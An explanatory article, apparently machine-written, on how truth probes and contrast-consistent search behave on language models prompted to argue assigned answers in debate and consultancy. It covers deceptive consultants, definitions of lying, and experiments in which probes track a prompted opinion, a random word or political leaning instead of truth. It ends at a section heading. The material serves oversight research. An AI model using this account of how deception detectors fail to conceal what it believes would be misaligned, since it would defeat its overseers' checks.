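# What truth directions measure in language models prompted to argue assigned answers

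## Oversight experiments with assigned answers and the probes used on them

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers. Several research groups have found a direction in these numbers, called a truth direction, that separates true statements from false ones. If a model defends a wrong answer while its position along the truth direction indicates that the right answer is true, the model may have known the right answer. That inference holds only if the direction still measures the model's knowledge when the model is prompted to argue a particular side, and it could be measuring several other things instead.

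The problem arises in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In many experiments in this field, researchers assign a model the answer it must argue for.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who is weaker than either. In consultancy, one model, the consultant, defends an answer and replies to the judge's questions, and the judge then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to Julian Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. The paper notes that consultancy has the same structure as everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

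In most of these experiments, the experimenter picks the answer a model must argue for. In a debate between two answers, one debater must get the wrong one. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time. Experimenters assign answers because current models mostly choose the correct one when given the choice. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick its own side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, and the model argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who blindly trusted such a model would score very well, so the experiment would not show how oversight copes with a model that misleads.

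Much later work follows the design of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The paper used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each question had two options, the correct answer and the best wrong one. Only the arguers could read the story. Arguments ran for three rounds within a limit of 900 words, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in the text. Each arguer had a private scratchpad that the judge could not see. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues ran every question with a consultant for the correct answer and with one for the wrong answer, so a judge was equally likely to face either.

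With GPT-4-Turbo arguing, language-model judges reached 76% accuracy in debate and 54% in consultancy, compared with 48% with no help. Human judges reached 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, by sampling many arguments and keeping the one a preference model rated highest, judges became less accurate. They suggest that models trained on human feedback begin as poor advocates of wrong answers, and that selecting for persuasion lets them find deceptive approaches.

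The basic design is still in use. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for each statement, both as debater and as consultant. The arguers had no hidden text to consult, and their advantage over the judges was their general ability. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues also had to add an instruction that each argument's reasoning stay consistent with its assigned side, because they feared that two debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise drift to the same position and say the same thing in different words.

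Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object to "forced false advocacy" because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not endorse may argue badly, which makes consultancy look weaker than it is. In their version, a model proposes and defends its own solution to a coding or logic task, and a critic is free to agree. This avoids forced advocacy but also excludes the cases oversight researchers most want to understand, in which a capable model argues against what it takes to be right.

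### Why it matters whether the arguer knew

In an experiment with assigned answers, the consultant given the wrong answer stands in for a future system that has the correct answer but acts to conceal it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues state that results of this kind hold only if current models, told to argue truthfully or untruthfully, can simulate aligned and misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

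A consultant that is merely mistaken does not simulate a deceiver, because it conceals nothing. A judge who believes it has missed an error rather than a lie. Published definitions separate the two by what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker knows or believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. It therefore scores honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing what it believes with the facts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in the same way, and adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

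Experimenters cannot assume that a model assigned a wrong answer knows the right one. In the experiment of Khan and colleagues, a language-model judge that could read the whole story chose correctly 92.5% of the time. If the consultants were about as accurate, then on about one question in thirteen, a consultant assigned the wrong answer may have been defending the answer it would have given anyway. The stronger models that Elasky and colleagues tested on harder tasks solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of them when simply asked to, so a model assigned a wrong answer on such tasks would often not know the right one.

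The usual remedy is to filter the questions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a collection of prompted lies and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence of what it believed. This filter identifies the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gives as the ordinary assistant with no incentive or instruction to say otherwise, though one correct reply is weak evidence because a belief should show up consistently. The filter doesn't show whether that belief changes when the model is told to argue for an assigned answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, in which case a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be better described as honest in its new context. They also regard role-play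 as ambiguous, because a model told to play a deceptive character may not be trying to mislead anyone.

Researchers disagree about when a model's false statement counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues count it as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier work requires only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. Under this looser definition, a filter on neutral answers is enough to show that a consultant lied. Under the stricter one, researchers have to find out what the model believes while it is arguing. They turn to its internals for this because its statements favour the assigned answer by design.

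### Activations, probes and truth directions

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, and these vectors are its activations. Most of the probes discussed here read the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Researchers usually read the vector at the last token of a statement, often the full stop. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last one has access to the whole statement.

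A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, here "true" or "false", from activations. In the form that Poulis and colleagues use, it computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is a vector that the training finds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector w is the truth direction for that layer. The score that the probe gives to a particular statement in a particular context is its readout.

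As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers and that, with μ already subtracted, true statements average (1.5, 0.5) and false ones average (−1.5, −0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first is one simple way to get a direction, and it gives w = (3, 1). A new statement with activation (0.8, −0.4) then scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = 2.0, which σ turns into a probability of 0.88. A statement at (−0.5, 0.9) scores −0.6, for a probability of 0.35. A statement at (−1, 3) has a much longer vector than either, but it scores exactly 0 because it is perpendicular to w.

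The score is a sum, so it doesn't show which numbers contributed to it. Adding 2 to the second number of the first statement raises its score from 2.0 to 4.0, whether that number carries information about truth, the topic, or the prompt's instructions.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 2.0 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −0.6, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives the false statements higher scores.

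### How Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the reference point for this method. They wrote thousands of short, uncontroversial statements. Each set used one template to match cities with their countries, match Spanish words with their English meanings, or compare two numbers. Further sets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or". The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

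Marks and Tegmark first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They gave it a prompt containing the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the statement was true. Then they replaced single activations with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far each replacement pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The replacements that had an effect were at the city's name, at the very end of the prompt, and at the statement's final word and full stop. They took their probe data from the final word and full stop. For the probes, they showed the models only bare statements, with no examples and no request to judge anything.

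Their preferred probe is the difference of averages from the toy case above. They compared it with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels. On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy with all three methods. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the result is hard to explain by surface features such as wording.

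True sentences are often also the expected ones, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether likelihood could explain the results by training a probe to separate probable from improbable text that had no factual content. It did well on the translations, where truth and probability go together, and worse than chance on sets where they diverge. (After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country.) They also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They added it to the activations of false statements and measured the change in the model's labels, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The results showed that a direction can predict truth accurately and still have little influence on the output. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the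 difference-of-averages direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

Later checks have mostly upheld the transfer result. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested classifiers that used only the wording of the statements, without any language model. Within the number comparisons, they scored 97% to 99%, so a high probe score on those sets shows little by itself. But a wording classifier trained on the number sets scored only 49% on the Spanish translations, where the published probes reach 97%. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced a model's trained weights with random ones and saw the AUROC drop from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, which rules out that the probe creates the direction by itself.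 They also transferred probes from simple statements to conjunctions, disjunctions and question answering.

A probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly on the 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% on the largest model. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that a feature may correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another, and a probe will pick up that feature if it varies strongly across the data. In statements about cities, one such feature is how closely the two places are associated, since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found the same reversal within one model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that was nearly perfect on city statements had an AUROC near 0 on their negations, but the reversal disappeared in the middle layers.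 Transfer to negated statements also seems to improve with model capability. Bao and colleagues saw it fail on all six of their topics in Llama 2 7B and succeed on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, though they counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

How well a probe works still depends on its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes transfer well among five types of truth, but a probe trained on a dataset of "expectation-inverted lying" scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those types. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists even when a particular probe fails to find it.

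Why models have such a direction is less settled. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a model can predict the next words better if it represents which kind of text it is processing. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer toy model and reports a matching pattern in pretrained models. If this explanation is right, the direction exists because it helps with prediction. Predicting an encyclopedia article well amounts to tracking truth, but predicting a transcript in which an advocate is about to make another false claim might require something else.

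None of the statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets comes from an argument, and no prompt told the model which answer to prefer. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties, such as "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial facts.

### One question, six readings

Suppose the question is whether Mercury or Venus has the higher average surface temperature. The answer is Venus, at about 465 °C, because its thick atmosphere traps heat. An experimenter assigns the consultant to argue for Mercury. The consultant can point out that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun and that its day side reaches about 430 °C. It writes a confident argument for a judge who knows little astronomy.

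A researcher applies a frozen probe, trained on plain statements and not retrained, to the activations at the end of the sentence "Venus is hotter on average than Mercury", which is placed after the consultant's argument. The readout is high, and it might be tracking any of the following.

1. Truth. Venus is hotter, and the readout follows the fact. It could do so even where the model itself would answer wrongly, since a probe that learned from correct labels may pick up information that the model's own answers leave unused.
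2. The model's default belief. Asked as the ordinary assistant, the model says Venus. Had it consistently said Mercury, the Mercury sentence would have scored high.
3. The belief of the persona, the character that the model plays in this context. A cynical advocate knows that Venus is the right answer, and a sincere champion of Mercury does not. The same model could play either.
4. The assigned answer. The straightforward version predicts a high score for Mercury. But a probe can also respond to this feature in reverse, and then Venus scores high merely because it is the answer that the prompt did not assign. Whenever the assigned answer is wrong, this looks exactly like hidden knowledge.
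5. Confidence or likelihood: how probable the model takes the answer to be, or how expected the sentence is as text.
6. Prominence, meaning how strongly some feature shows in the activations, whatever its relation to truth. After several paragraphs in praise of Mercury, a sentence that contradicts them may stand out for that reason alone.

Only the second and third describe something the model could be said to believe, and they can disagree. Repeating the experiment with a consultant arguing for Venus tests whether the probe measures the reversed version of the fourth, because the high score should then move to Mercury. A probe that measures truth, default belief or likelihood would still score Venus higher. Separating those three takes questions that the model gets wrong, or questions where it assigns the right answer a lower probability.

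## What contrast-consistent search finds instead of knowledge

Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on statements already labelled true or false. Such labels reflect what the researcher knows, which may differ from what the model knows, and nobody can supply them for questions beyond human ability. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and which Marks and Tegmark later compared with their own method. CCS searches for a direction along which opposite answers to the same question get opposite scores. The idea is that truth behaves this way and few other features in a model do. If that were right, a researcher could apply CCS directly to an arguer to find out what it knows.

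### How the method works

CCS turns each question in a set of yes-no questions into a contrast pair, which is the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One of these texts is true and the other false, but CCS has no information about which. It then takes the model's activation at the last token of each text.

The two activations differ partly for a reason unrelated to truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, subtracting each group's average activation from every activation in it. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so the final word alone should no longer separate them.

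A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a probability. Call the result p(yes) for the text that ends in "Yes" and p(no) for the other. Training looks for the probe that minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could satisfy this term by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The squared minimum is the confidence term, which is meant to prevent this and is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

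CCS answers a question by averaging p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and it counts any average above 0.5 as "Yes". If p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing every answer of a perfectly consistent probe swaps p(yes) and p(no), which changes neither term of the loss. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test questions and reported the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels, using statements joined by "and".

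Picking the better-scoring sign for a direction guarantees a score of at least 50%. It would also make it possible to mistake a direction that tracks only the assigned answer for one that tracks knowledge. If every consultant had to defend the wrong answer, that direction would score 100% with its sign reversed.

### The case for CCS

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately.

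The experiment most similar to prompting a model to argue an assigned answer used misleading prompts. Each question followed a series of other questions with wrong answers, which might lead a model to answer wrongly too. Most of the models were as accurate as before. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of Google's T5 model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the main evidence that CCS can recover something the output leaves out, but it is weak. It comes from one model, and it depends on which activations CCS uses. With activations from the decoder, the half of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues also found that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar, not because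 it imitated the wrong answers.

Burns et al. presented their results as a first step towards discovering what models know, "distinct from what they say". They noted that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. They had not tested the method on models that lie, and expected that it might need changes for that use to make sure it recovers whether the input is true and not what the model says.

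### Why a low loss does not identify knowledge

The argument for CCS depends on truth being one of very few features with a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss itself does not support this assumption.

Take any yes-or-no property of questions, and let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not. The property might be that the right answer is "Yes", that the question has more than ten words, or that the prompt assigned the answer "Yes". Their first theorem states that a probe with p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q) achieves the lowest possible loss and that its answers reproduce h. The proof only requires putting these values into the formulas:

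- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Confidence: h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is zero, and min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.
- Answer: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because the function σ only approaches those values. Given any probe p and any property g, we can build a new probe by replacing p(yes) with 1 − p(yes) and p(no) with 1 − p(no) wherever p's answer differs from g. The new probe answers according to g on every question and has the same loss as p. In symbols, it is p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where f is p's answer and a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, which extends "exactly one of the two" to probabilities.

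This result needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term looks for probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1, so a probe that had to give every text the same output would do best at 0.4, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues make the term symmetrical:

confidence = min{p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes), 1 − p(no)}²

For instance, if a probe gives 0.7 and 0.2, reversing the answer gives 0.3 and 0.8. The original confidence term rises from 0.04 to 0.09, while the symmetrical one stays at 0.04. The consistency term is 0.01 either way.

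Suppose a model is prompted to argue assigned answers to four questions, and two of those answers are wrong. One probe outputs the model's default belief, which is right on all four questions, with a probability of 0.8. Another outputs the assigned answer with a probability of 0.99.

| Question | Right answer | Assigned answer | Belief probe: p(yes), p(no) | Assignment probe: p(yes), p(no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
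| Is Venus hotter on average than Mercury? | Yes | No | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | Yes | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Is the Nile in South America? | No | Yes | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Is gold less dense than water? | No | No | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.01, 0.99 |

Each pair of probabilities adds up to one, so the consistency term is zero for every question. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04 on each question for the belief probe and 0.01² = 0.0001 for the assignment probe, so these are also their average losses over the four questions. The assignment probe is right only half the time, but its loss is 400 times lower than that of the belief probe, which is always right. The symmetrical term doesn't change these losses, because 1 − p(yes) equals p(no) when the two probabilities add up to one, so the extra entries repeat the ones already there.

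Training can partly reduce the belief probe's disadvantage by lengthening the vector w. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, point out that the loss pushes a probe from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 whatever probabilities the model itself holds. At best, then, the output of CCS shows which answer a model accepts, not how sure it is. In the example, multiplying w by 3.3 turns 0.8 into 0.99. But models are rarely equally sure of everything. If one of the four beliefs had a probability of only 0.55, the same multiplication would raise it to only 0.66, leaving a confidence term of about 0.12. A prompt can state the assigned answer as plainly for a hard question as for an easy one, so the loss favours the assignment wherever the model is unsure.

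The two theorems prove that such probes exist as functions of the questions, but not that CCS will find one in practice. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these functions. The one that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues describe the feature that these factors favour as the most prominent. That feature might be knowledge, but nothing in the loss requires it to be.

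### What the probes learned instead

To find out what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. In most of the experiments, they trained new probes on an ordinary prompt and on an altered one and compared the results. Besides CCS, they used two standard methods that don't use logical constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorted the data into two clusters. They applied both to the difference between the two activations of each contrast pair. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

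The first experiment gave Chinchilla prompts about whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Without the extra word, all three methods classified the reviews well. With it, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did CCS from many of its starting points, sometimes perfectly.

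Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same extra word, so a CCS probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. A probe can achieve a low loss by combining the word with the label, giving a high probability to "positive" with Banana and "negative" with Shed, and a low probability to the other two. Normalisation removes the label but leaves this combination. Truth has the same form in this task, because a probe for truth would give a high probability to "positive" on a good review and "negative" on a bad one, so a normalisation that removed every such combination would remove truth as well.

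A real dataset would not have "Banana" inserted into it, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after the review said, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The prompt then asked for the reader's own view and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the reviews' sentiment. The pattern was similar in most of the other models and datasets, and in every layer of Chinchilla tested. One mention of Alice's opinion was too weak to produce this result in T5-FLAN-XXL, but with five mentions the methods mostly predicted her opinion.

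In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the passage being classified. The task was to choose between two topics for a short passage. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except on passages about companies, where she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes on Chinchilla differed only in their random starting points, but on new passages about companies, almost half predicted the wrong answer Alice would give and the rest predicted the right one. All did fairly well on other topics, so the errors were specific to Alice's views. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the right answer. The result did not hold for the other models. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate, and those on T5-11B had mainly learned whether a passage was about a company.

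The fourth experiment compared three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a distracting feature. A plain prompt asked whether an answer was true, another told the model to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, and the last attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means, though the differences were less regular on the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions. A defender of CCS could reply that the instructions changed how the model processed the question, but that would not make CCS much more useful for arguers, whose prompts contain many more instructions.

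In the last experiment, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. Scott Emmons had already noticed in 2023 that PCA is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the results of Burns and colleagues, where PCA's average accuracy is 70.1% and CCS's is 71.2%. This suggests that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and the special loss adds little. Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency of truth entirely, which is too strong. Let a and b be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes their averages zero, so the variance of their difference is the average of a² + b² − 2ab. This is large when both scores are extreme and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the confidence and consistency terms in the CCS loss reward. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favours much the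 same directions as CCS, and both will find any strong feature that changes sign between the two texts.

The activations in these experiments still contained information about truth. Logistic regression trained with correct labels worked well in all of them, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, which overstates how well it would do on new examples. In the plots for the altered film-review prompts, the activations form two large groups based on Alice's opinion or the random word, and each group splits further by the content of the review.

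### From Alice to an arguer

A prompt that tells a model to argue for an answer resembles the Alice prompt, because both name an answer that the experimenter chose without regard to the truth. When a researcher then adds "Yes" or "No" to form a contrast pair, at least two features can satisfy the CCS loss: whether the added answer is correct, and whether it matches the assigned one. The second is probably more prominent, since an instruction to defend an answer is more direct than a remark about what Alice thinks, and an argument of several paragraphs repeats the answer many times. With T5-FLAN-XXL, it was repetition of Alice's opinion that led CCS to track it.

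The comparison is limited because the prompt describes Alice but doesn't instruct the model to take her side. More importantly, Farquhar and colleagues trained new probes on the altered prompts, so those probes could pick up whatever feature was prominent there. A frozen probe's direction is already fixed. A prominent new feature can change its score only to the extent that the feature has a component along that direction, as in the toy case where adding to the second number of an activation raised the score. The experiments are therefore a strong reason not to train an unsupervised probe on arguers, but much weaker evidence about a probe trained on plain statements and then applied to arguers.

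Farquhar and colleagues also warn that they do not know whether their probes track Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" as her opinion and again as the final label, so a feature that registers only whether the two words match would produce the same results. Similarly, if a probe favours Mercury after a model is told to argue for Mercury, the model may have come to treat the claim as true in its role, or the probe may be responding to the repeated name. An experimenter could test this by assigning "the planet closest to the Sun" instead of naming Mercury. The experiment on companies is harder to explain by matching words, because Alice never states a view on the final passage, but its results are also the least consistent.

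### How many truth-like features there are

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, accepts that a model may represent several truth-like features, such as what the model believes and what a human would say. Burns argues that there should be only a few, because representing one particular person's beliefs is of little use to a model unless the prompt asks about that person. Researchers could then list all the candidates and use a little more information to identify the right one. For example, on questions too hard for people, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident.

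Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that models can represent many features, and that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict text from the internet. They credit Huben with an early version of this objection, made in 2022 and based on language models' ability to play roles. A simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so they expect that adding more rules of logic to the loss would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann give the general reason. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals one. "True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the laws of probability, just as "true" does.

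Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, with simple factual sentences and their negations. The linear probes reached very low losses, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were right only 53% to 56% of the time, so they were picking up something other than truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann used small neural networks instead of linear probes, they could identify the feature in two of the three layers they examined. It was whether the sentence contained a negation, which normalisation was supposed to hide. This may partly be because LLaMA 30b is an older model, since Bao and colleagues found that probes trained with labels carry over to negations better in more capable models.

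Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, made the most direct attempt to count truth-like directions. He used the language models UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. He trained a series of CCS probes, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. Mixtures of these directions often worked as well, so he estimated that choosing the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to distinguish about a million candidates.

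Burns replied that the directions might be equivalent in practice, if they all sort statements into the same two groups. Another of Roger's results supports this. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance accuracy when he removed the single direction between the average activations of true and false statements. Even perpendicular probes can depend on the same difference. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each separate the groups, but removing the component along (1, 1) moves both averages to (0, 0), so neither probe can tell them apart.

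So the number of perpendicular probes is a poor measure of how many truth-like features a model has. For an arguer, the relevant number is how many low-loss probes give different answers to the same question, and the Alice experiments show that there can be at least two. Burns's reason for expecting few features also doesn't apply here, because it excludes viewpoints specified in the prompt, and an arguer's prompt specifies one.

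Roger also found that random directions, with no training, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the better sign could be chosen. Comparing CCS with 50% therefore makes it look better than it is. Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95%, as CCS does on those datasets, still removes four in five errors. In Roger's experiments, trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than the 0.2 a probe would get by assigning every answer a probability of 0.4. These probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, yet their answers were usually correct. The loss is a poor guide to whether a probe has found the truth, since probes on LLaMA 30b had low loss but were inaccurate, while probes on UnifiedQA were accurate without low loss.

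### Unsupervised truth probes since 2023

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reported more encouraging results with models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Probes trained on the models' middle layers in contexts where the answers were truthful, including unsupervised probes, generalized to contexts where the answers were untruthful. Training a probe where the model is truthful avoids the situation Farquhar and colleagues created, in which the distracting feature is already present during training.

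Researchers still use and modify CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn and found that one is necessary for a different reason than the one originally given. It replaces the loss with a linear problem that has an exact solution and needs no training from random starting points. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on CCS and still interprets the probe's output as the model's "internal estimate of the truth". The 2023 theorems apply to that interpretation as much as to the original.

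Other unsupervised methods now do better on ordinary benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its accuracy was 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CCS reached 63.0% and 67.0%, even with its best layer and the better sign. But the new method relies on the model's next-word probabilities, which change when a prompt assigns the model an answer. Its higher accuracy under neutral prompts therefore does not show that it would work on models prompted to argue.

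*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compared CCS, PCA, prompting methods and several new combinations, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the model had to identify the correct solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. They usually lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. Prominence would explain this ordering if a character's agreement stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense does.

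They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, which are labeled for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning, which is unrelated to accuracy. All the methods predicted leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but when it was about accuracy, all except combinations of many PCA directions still matched leaning better. Asking for the truth in the prompt was not enough for the methods to find it. This result is harder to interpret because Llama 3.1 8B may be too small to have learned whether many of the politicians' claims are accurate.

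Canavan and colleagues' results also bear on Burns's proposal to recognise the model's own belief by where it is confident. They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and measured how widely the scores varied on each. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but in every unsupervised method the scores for political claims varied almost as much as those for mathematics, or more. A confident score from probes like these is therefore not evidence that the model knows the answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that one prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

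Labels from easier tasks did not reliably solve the problem either. Canavan and colleagues took one probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, with correct labels, and applied it unchanged to the harder material. On the political statements, it also matched political leaning better than accuracy.

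## Why training data can fail to separate truth from the assigned answer

Even correct labels determine only which examples a probe must separate, not which property it uses to separate them. If two properties match on every training example, a probe trained on one is also trained on the other. Truth and the assigned answer match wherever a model is supposed to answer truthfully, and researchers usually train truth probes in those contexts.

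### One probe with two names

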